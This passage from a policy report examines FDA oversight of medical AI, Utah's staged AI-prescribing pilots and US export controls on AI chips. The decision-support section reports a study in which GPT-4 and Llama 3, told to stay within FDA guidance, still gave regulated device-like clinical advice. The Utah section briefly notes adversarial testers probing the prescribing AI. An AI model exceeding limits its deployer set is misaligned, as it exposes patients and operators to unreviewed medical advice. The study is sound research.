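Submitted files also let the FDA learn about weak products that never reach patients, and they give the public some of the evidence. The college builds its own catalogue of radiology AI mainly from 510(k) summaries, which exempt devices would not have. However, Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA does not publish most of what companies submit.

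One argument against relying on device-by-device clearance is that a clearance file describes performance on a few chosen sets of scans, while hospitals have different machines and patients, and both change. The Radiological Society of North America itself reported that many radiology practices find that AI models perform worse than expected on their own patients. Harrison.ai says that data from millions of patients in Australia, Britain and Europe should count as evidence in American reviews.

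The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) opposes the exemption, citing an older generation of software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms. American clinics widely adopted the software, but later studies found more false alarms and no clear reduction in deaths. The center presents this as a warning against weaker review. However, the FDA had reviewed such software before sale, and research in ordinary clinics exposed the problem.

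Such research is still rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. He could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Clearance has not led most companies to find out whether their products help patients, and an exemption alone would not have done so either.

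Useful monitoring requires data from many hospitals. Suppose a hospital sees 50 infarcts a month and the software's miss rate rises from 14% to 24%. The software would miss an average of 12 infarcts a month instead of seven, a difference that chance could easily hide in any one month. Across twenty such hospitals, misses would rise from 140 to 240, too large a rise to put down to chance. This calculation assumes that each hospital checks the software against the final diagnosis, including for scans the software did not flag. The independent national registry proposed by the college would pool results from many sites, whereas the petition left each company to design its own monitoring plan.

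The FDA could collect both kinds of evidence. The law lists postmarket surveillance among the special controls the agency can impose on class II devices, so it could require a registry and keep the 510(k). If the registry showed that experienced companies' new products performed as well in hospitals as in their 510(k) submissions, the agency would have the evidence it found missing from the petition.

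Newer software will make it harder to review findings one by one. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device designation to a program that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation brings closer contact with reviewers and priority review, but it is not a clearance. A draft report can mention almost anything visible in a scan, so no company could test every sentence the program might write. In August the FDA (2026) had asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

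## Medical AI outside full review: exempt categories, trial exemptions and Utah's staged permissions

The FDA refused the exemption Harrison.ai requested for radiology software, but Congress had already created a broader one for a different kind of medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some programs that advise doctors from the legal definition of a medical device, and their makers do not have to apply for the exclusion. Harrison.ai's petition would have kept the special controls, but makers of excluded software have no duties under device law for that software, so they do not have to report its malfunctions to the FDA.

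### The four tests for decision-support software

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that clinical decision support software falls outside device law only if it passes four tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
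3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Programs that look for disease in scans fail the first test, however well they explain themselves.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third test narrowly, so a program that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options generally failed it. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

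The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026 with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program passes the other tests. Such a program is still legally a device. The FDA has only promised not to act, and a later commissioner could withdraw that promise without asking Congress. The European Commission's comfort letters gave companies a similarly weak assurance, but the FDA's promise covers a whole class of programs without individual letters.

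Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented them as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance never mentions AI specifically.

### A blood-thinner program on both sides of the line

Consider a program for family doctors whose patients have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It reads the patient's age, kidney test results and other medicines from the medical record, and lists suitable blood thinners. Beside each medicine it shows the relevant passage of the guideline and the patient data it used. This version should pass all four tests. Small changes would alter the result:

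| Change to the program | Test in question | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Shows one medicine because the others are unsuitable for this patient | Third | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Shows one medicine although several would be suitable | Third | Device |
| Shows the same list without the reasons | Fourth | Device |
| Shows the list to the patient instead of the doctor | Third | Device |
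| Advises emergency staff who must act within minutes | Fourth | Device |
| Reads the heart tracing itself to detect the condition | First | Device |

Only the last change requires a different kind of analysis. The others alter the display, the audience or the setting, and all of them could use the same model. Some of them still affect the risk. A doctor who can see that the program used a three-year-old kidney result can disregard the advice, but a patient may not know that the result matters, and emergency staff may not have time to check it.

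However, the fourth test does not depend on whether doctors read the reasons. A doctor who accepts the first medicine on the list forty times a day without reading them relies on the program as much as if it showed none. Adding a panel of references may therefore move a product out of device law without making it safer, much like the "human veneers" that Yew and colleagues expect under the EU's AI Act.

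The company applies the tests to its own product and need not tell the FDA what it decided. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, another law firm's guide, warns that a product's labelling, marketing claims or use in urgent decisions can bring it back under FDA oversight, though the FDA has to notice first. Congress also let the FDA, after a public process, bring a type of excluded software back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. Since makers of excluded software don't report to the FDA, the agency would have to find evidence of harm elsewhere.

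### Language models that give device-like advice

The maker of the blood-thinner program can decide exactly what appears on the screen, but a language model writes a new answer each time, so its maker cannot check every answer against the four tests.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024, published in a journal in 2025), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 a range of clinical scenarios and told them to stay within the FDA's guidelines. Both models still readily gave advice of the kind that the FDA regulates as a device, although the agency had not authorised any language model for decision support.

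Device-like advice can be correct and may even save a life. For example, a model that correctly tells someone what to do for a patient in an emergency is giving device-like advice, because the person has no time to check it. The study is evidence about whether a developer can keep a model inside an exempt category by telling it to stay there. It used the 2022 guidance, and some answers it counted as device-like because they recommended a single treatment might now fall under the FDA's promise not to enforce.

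The two models are several generations old, and current ones may follow such instructions more closely. That would help a company that sells hospitals a language model for a defined purpose. It would not settle the regulatory status of a general chatbot, because the four tests depend on what the maker intends. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient even if its maker never marketed it for medicine, and a maker that has proposed no medical use has no application to file.

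### Permission to run a trial

A company that cannot use the exclusion may need to test its product on patients before it can get clearance, but it normally may not ship an uncleared device. An investigational device exemption lets a sponsor, usually the manufacturer or a researcher, supply the device for a study.

The permission required depends on the risk to the people in the study. If the device poses a potentially serious risk, the sponsor needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research. The sponsor may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. For a study without significant risk, the sponsor needs only the board's approval and does not apply to the FDA. The sponsor judges the risk first, and the board may disagree. Some diagnostic studies are exempt from most of these requirements,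 for example when the test is non-invasive and doctors confirm its results by an established method.

The permission a medical AI trial needs can depend more on the study's design than on the product. Suppose a hospital had tested Harrison.ai's stroke software before it was cleared in 2026. If the hospital had run the program silently and compared its results with the radiologists' reports, it would probably have needed little permission. If the program had reordered the queue while radiologists still read every scan, a review board might reasonably have judged the risk not significant. If the program had cleared patients to go home without a radiologist seeing their scans, the sponsor would almost certainly have needed the FDA's approval for the trial, since a missed stroke can kill.

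The FDA typically receives a few hundred new applications for significant-risk studies a year, compared with roughly 3,000 510(k) submissions. It does not receive applications for lower-risk studies, so there is no comparable count of them. Makers of AI devices seem to run few trials of either kind, judging by Lunde's search for registered trials. Most makers can test their software on stored scans, as Harrison.ai did. This exposes no patient to the software's mistakes, but it cannot show how doctors respond to the software.

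### Devices for rare conditions

Under the humanitarian device exemption, a maker does not have to prove that a device is effective, which might be impossible when few people have the disease. The condition must affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, and there must be no comparable approved device available. The maker must still show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, and generally may not sell the device at a profit. A local committee must also approve its use at each hospital.

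The FDA has approved fewer than 100 devices this way since the 1990s, often only one or two a year. AI makers have rarely, if ever, used this route. Only 54 of the AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2025 took any route other than a 510(k).

The cost of a 510(k) particularly discourages software that detects rare diseases. The exemption can help if doctors order the test for a few patients with unusual symptoms, but not if the software searches every scan. This is because the FDA counts the people whom doctors would test with a diagnostic device, not the people who have the disease. If a disease appears in one scan in 10,000, a program that checked 8,000 patients a year would reach the limit and on average find fewer than one case.

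### Hospitals that make their own software

Under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a hospital may make a device and use it on its own patients without the certificate that a commercial maker would often need.

Suppose a children's hospital trains a model to measure brain tumours because the products on the market were trained on scans of adults. The hospital must record why an equivalent commercial product cannot meet its patients' specific needs, or cannot meet them well enough. It must run a quality management system, meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements, document the design, review its experience with the software and correct faults. It must also publish a declaration identifying the device and give the national authority information on request. It may not produce the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity.

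The hospital itself judges whether a commercial product is good enough. It may have a financial reason to decide that it isn't, if it has already paid its engineers and a commercial licence costs €100,000 a year. But its doctors know their patients and can compare the software's measurements with what surgeons later find, which most American makers cannot easily do. Both the benefits and the mistakes stay within one institution.

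The ban on transfers limits both the damage a bad model can do and how widely a good one can be used. A second children's hospital with the same problem would have to build its own software, unless the first hospital went through the ordinary process and became a commercial manufacturer. If someone else starts selling a suitable product, the first hospital's justification may lapse even though its software works.

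Hospitals do not have to enter these devices in the EU's central device database, so there is no reliable count of how many use AI. Anyone who wanted one would have to collect the declarations hospital by hospital. National authorities can inspect the paperwork, but they learn about a particular model only if they look for it.

### Utah's waivers for AI prescribing

Utah has tried to get more information from its exceptions by granting them one company at a time. State law lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicines. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily set aside state rules like this one for a named company, which the state calls "regulatory mitigation". According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency responsible for the rule must also sign the agreement, which lasts up to 12 months. The office may extend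 the agreement and can end it at any time.

The first medical waiver went to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, for an AI that renews prescriptions. The agreement dates from October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI checks the existing prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It can renew nearly 200 common medicines, including some for diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose.

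In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal the AI decided, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The office says in its published answers that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the second promise. Patients can still sue, since the agreement does not limit their legal remedies.

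#### Three phases, and what the first one can measure

In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check a random sample, about 10%, according to Dinsmore. The company needs the office's approval to move from the first phase to the second.

Originally, Doctronic could apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. With nearly 200 medicines on the list, that might have meant little more than one prescription for each. The office has since required 250 for each group of medicines and has removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. If 250 renewals in a group contain no serious errors, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors in that group is below about 1.2%. A group that patients rarely request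 may never reach 250, in which case physicians will keep checking every renewal in it.

Another Utah pilot, for psychiatric medicines, sets stricter thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 cases, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

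Physicians' agreement with the AI is an imperfect measure of its safety. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may approve it out of habit, which raises the agreement rate even though the AI has not improved. If the physician works for the company, each disagreement may also delay when the company can stop paying for full review. A more informative test would have some physicians decide without seeing the AI's answer and others, who do not work for the company, settle the differences.

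Doctronic's own evidence has a different weakness. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Those patients had new complaints, whereas renewing a prescription depends more on noticing that a familiar medicine has stopped working or started to cause harm.

#### Results so far

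About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short account in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports and knew of no serious safety incident. When Doctronic's clinicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated none of the cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

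These results come from the phase in which physicians approved everything, so they reflect the combined system more than the AI alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed measuring most outcomes until later phases, though it had heard from people who liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but that the company expected to move to automated renewals soon.

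The state could still learn a great deal from the monthly reports. Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and any complaint or harm it learns of. It must also supply a random selection of cases. The data on refusals are especially useful because they might show that the AI turns away many patients whom a doctor would have helped.

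### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after the service was running. In a letter of April 20, 11 of its 14 members urged the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect or a new drug interaction. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before launch.

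The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), signed jointly with the AI office, said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the final agreement included many of their suggestions. It described the pilot as "already operating safely at the standard of care" because physicians were still approving every renewal. The AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals. The agencies also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

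Physicians approve every renewal in the first phase, which is a good reason not to stop it. The board's concern about the later phases remains, because they are meant to remove that approval. Whether those phases are safe depends partly on what would happen without the AI. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, a program that asks every patient about side effects could be more thorough than current practice, even if it is less thorough than a good consultation. The state could test this by comparing Doctronic's patients with similar patients whose doctors renew their medicines in the usual way.

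Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes the shortage behind the pilot, in which many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor and doctors are usually not paid for renewing prescriptions by email. Associations of physicians and pharmacists had nevertheless objected that AI "should NOT be making care decisions". Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thought the pilot deserved analysis rather than dismissal. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists among her concerns that the state planned no independent evaluation, that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, and that patients who renew a prescription without a visit may miss preventive care.

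Utah has since changed its procedure. The medical board now has an AI working group that discusses proposals with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before approval, and outside evaluators will vet new applications. The office's contract with its latest participant, Nolla Health (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Because Utah sets terms case by case, it could improve the second contract after seeing complaints about the first, whereas a blanket rule would have fixed the terms for everyone at the start.

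### Acne prescriptions in stages

Nolla Health's pilot, which opened on October 5, 2026, goes further than renewals because its AI starts new treatment. An adult with acne pays $4.99 a month, answers a questionnaire and uses a phone to scan their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It may prescribe only low-risk topical treatments, such as tretinoin or clindamycin. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

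Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) described:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
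| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | None given |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. It cannot reach the third stage before December 28, 2026.

The first stage can detect a poor system but not a slightly unsafe one. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's decisions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. But if one patient in 200 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 100. This matters less for acne creams than for heart medicines, because serious reactions to the creams should be rare and patients can usually stop using them.

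Sampling in the third stage is much less likely to catch individual mistakes. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a 10% sample would on average include one of them. The others would be found only if the patient complained or got worse. The company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours and then return to having physicians review every case.

The early stages are expensive because two physicians must review each of the first 100 patients, who pay less than $5 a month. The company probably loses money until the state lets it reduce the checking, which gives it strong reasons both to produce the evidence the state wants and to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour. The state says that it verifies the key figures and that independent auditors will examine anonymised decisions.

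Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company has already tested its system on more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). He hopes to include patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. The pilot's evidence comes from adults with mild or moderate acne, so it cannot show whether these uses would be safe. Utah would have to change the agreement or sign a new one before the AI could treat those patients.

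Utah can waive only its own laws, and its agreement leaves Nolla responsible for any federal permission it needs. A program that analyses photographs of a patient's face and gives the result to the patient appears to fail the first and third tests for excluded software. If the FDA treated Nolla's software as a device that needed clearance, the company could not sell it without that clearance, even with the state's approval.

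## Export licences for AI chips

The United States cannot take back a chip that has reached another country, whereas Utah can end a prescribing pilot at any time, so American officials try to make their decisions before the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, requires licences for the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models, mainly out of concern about China. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had designed a product to fit the previous version.

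### How BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to an online retailer in Shanghai. It starts with the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, BIS has controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also controls some slower chips with a high performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining many small chips.

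The seller then considers the destination. A sale of H200s to China, including Hong Kong, needs a licence. A Malaysian company could generally buy the same chips without one until November 2026.

The buyer and the purpose also matter. Military uses can require a licence even for less powerful products. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. If the Shanghai retailer were on that list, the seller would have little reason to apply.

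A licence exception lets sellers of certain slower data-centre chips and powerful gaming cards send BIS a notice, and officials then have 25 days to decide whether to demand a full application. The H200 is too powerful to qualify.

If the seller needs a licence, BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Before 2026, the Shanghai retailer's order would have faced a presumption of denial.

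### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The October 2022 rule applied to chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A chip below either threshold avoided the licence requirement. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the links slowed from 600 to 400. The H800, which followed in 2023, had the same processing performance as the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, but its links ran at 400 instead of 900.

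Slow links between chips matter most when thousands of them train one model together, so the change made the H800 worse for the use that most worried the government. But good engineers could make up for much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added the density test. Nvidia responded with three new chips for China:

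| Chip | Limit it had to stay under | Its figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Link speed of 600 GB/s (2022 rule) | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400, for a chip of its density | 2,368 |
| L20 | Density of 3.2, for a chip of its TPP | 3.1 |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 |

The H20's processing performance was only 1.3% below its limit. BIS no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia gave the chip the full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100's. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it a poor chip for training. But it was a good chip for running finished models, because memory speed often matters more than processing when a model is answering questions.

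In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI in China, she would control it the very next day. But the H20 went uncontrolled for another 16 months, until the Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that the chip needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration changed its mind and promised licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

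The H800 was on the market for about seven months before the government restricted it, and the A800 and the H20 for about a year each. Whether Nvidia was gaming the rule depends on the chip. The H800 kept most of the H100's value, while the H20 was much weaker at training. The government could have used an open-ended standard instead, such as a ban on selling chips "useful for advanced AI", but then Nvidia could not have known which products it was allowed to sell.

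### The rule of January 15, 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on January 15 with the rule that moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits, and its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months before the rule.

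A chip that meets both limits gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also supplies a long certification:

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| US supply | Sales to China will not delay American customers' orders for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips for American users |
| Volume | China and Macau will get no more than half the processing performance that American customers have received from the same chip |
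| Testing | An independent laboratory in the US will confirm the specifications of every shipment |
| Customer | No military or weapons use and no buyer on the Entity List; a description of the buyer's customer checks and physical security |
| Remote access | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places; no access for military users |

The volume condition limits exports to half of a chip's American sales, so Nvidia could not export a chip redesigned only for China, which would have no American sales. The exporter must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. These requirements do more to discourage another H20 than any change to the performance limits could.

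The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Sales figures appear in invoices, and a laboratory can measure a chip. It is harder to show that the factory capacity used to make an H200 would not otherwise have gone to a chip for an American customer. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, but its job ends before the chips leave the country. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule itself requires the laboratory to assess only technical capabilities and functions.

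The cloud conditions are broader than the others. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to share the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name. Read literally, this condition forbids a cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, and Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models this way. To enforce this, BIS would have to find out that the company had trained the model on those particular chips.

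The rule covers only exports from the United States. Chips going straight from a factory in Taiwan to China still face the presumption of denial, as do chips for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. A company in Shanghai could therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), one reason for routing the chips through the United States was that it let the government collect a 25% tariff.

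BIS forecast 100 extra applications a year, which would take 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. In the same document, it estimated 29.7 minutes for an ordinary application. An exporter could hardly document its supply chain, gather a buyer's security procedures and list its cloud customers in either time, so the official estimate evidently leaves out most of the work.

### Applications, approvals and shipments

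Licence files are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the records for these chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reported that the approvals came in 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. In a single application, Nvidia had asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, which runs China's largest messaging service.

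BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to export. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some requests may still have been pending and several sellers may have applied to supply the same buyer. Under the volume condition, exporters could ship every approved chip only if American customers had received about 1.76 million chips.

The choice of buyers caused more controversy than the total number of chips. Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former official Chris McGuire called this astonishing and questioned whether there had been any serious security review.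 He spoke of chips sent to these companies, but the figures are for approvals. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some of the buyers on its list only after BIS had approved their licences.

The Pentagon's list does not itself bar a company from receiving an export licence. BIS asks whether a buyer is a "military end user" under its own definition. The Commerce Department responded to the criticism by saying that its rule had added significant security requirements. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. If so, the formal policy was case-by-case review, but reviewers had a strong indication that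 they were expected to approve.

#### A second permission, from Beijing

BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but nobody had delivered any chips. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun and described the quantity as "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The records that Mast published in November still marked the licences as approved but not shipped.

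The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which also required import licences for the chips and granted them case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. American case-by-case review covered only buyers in China and Macau, so under both governments' rules Hong Kong was almost the only place those chips could go. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run them.

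Deliveries then increased, and several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

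Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping the chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had championed sales to China, had stepped down the week before, and the company had set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Neither government had formally banned the sales.

### The AI diffusion rule

The January 2026 rule covered a few chips and one main destination. A year earlier, in its last week in office, the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. The rule would then have relaxed that requirement according to the country, the size of the order and the buyer. BIS measured the allowances in TPP; the table gives them as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

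| Buyer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Companies in 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence, if the buyer certified that it met the conditions |
| Companies in most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, then a presumption of denial |
| Small buyers in those countries | Up to about 1,700 chips a year each after notifying BIS, outside the country's cap |
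| Approved national data-centre operators | Up to about 320,000 chips each over two years |
| Approved global operators from the US or an ally | No licence for each sale, but at least 75% of their AI computing had to stay in the US and allied countries, and no more than 7% could be in any one other country |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The rule also placed controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which the other chip rules had left alone.

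This design would have saved BIS a lot of work, because officials would have examined a cloud company's security once and let it build data centres in dozens of countries, instead of reviewing each order. Approving users would also have shown officials where large amounts of computing power were going. However, the allowance for small buyers was easy to abuse. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have bought 51,000, more than a country's cap.

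Countries in the middle group resented the caps, and the chip industry fought the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But BIS did not remove it from the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty over which parts still applied. Companies relied on a promise of non-enforcement, like the makers of some clinical software.

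No general replacement appeared during that time. Instead, the administration negotiated with individual governments and approved particular projects. In November 2025, for example, it authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, for each of two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It loosened controls on the Emirates further in July 2026. A few days later, Kessler told Congress that the diffusion rule was not worth replacing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

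In about six months, BIS approved 879,868 chips for Chinese companies through case-by-case licensing. Together they had more than 17 times the processing performance that the diffusion rule would have allowed India over three years under its ordinary cap. India could have received more through the approved operators, but the controls are aimed at China.

#### The remote access rule of November 2026

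A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Technopolis News reports signs that every leading Chinese AI model has trained on Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. On November 19, 2026, BIS put into force a rule meant to prevent such access. Sellers now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

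"Large" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over linked buildings. Keeping the buildings separate might still work, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

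The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule at the same time. The United States has gone from a worldwide system with caps to a narrower one that names countries and customers, though the new system again requires licences for exports to places that had not needed them.

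The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule before taking comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to release it. Investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That would be many times what Nvidia earned from licensed H200 sales in its best quarter.

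### Samsung and SK hynix

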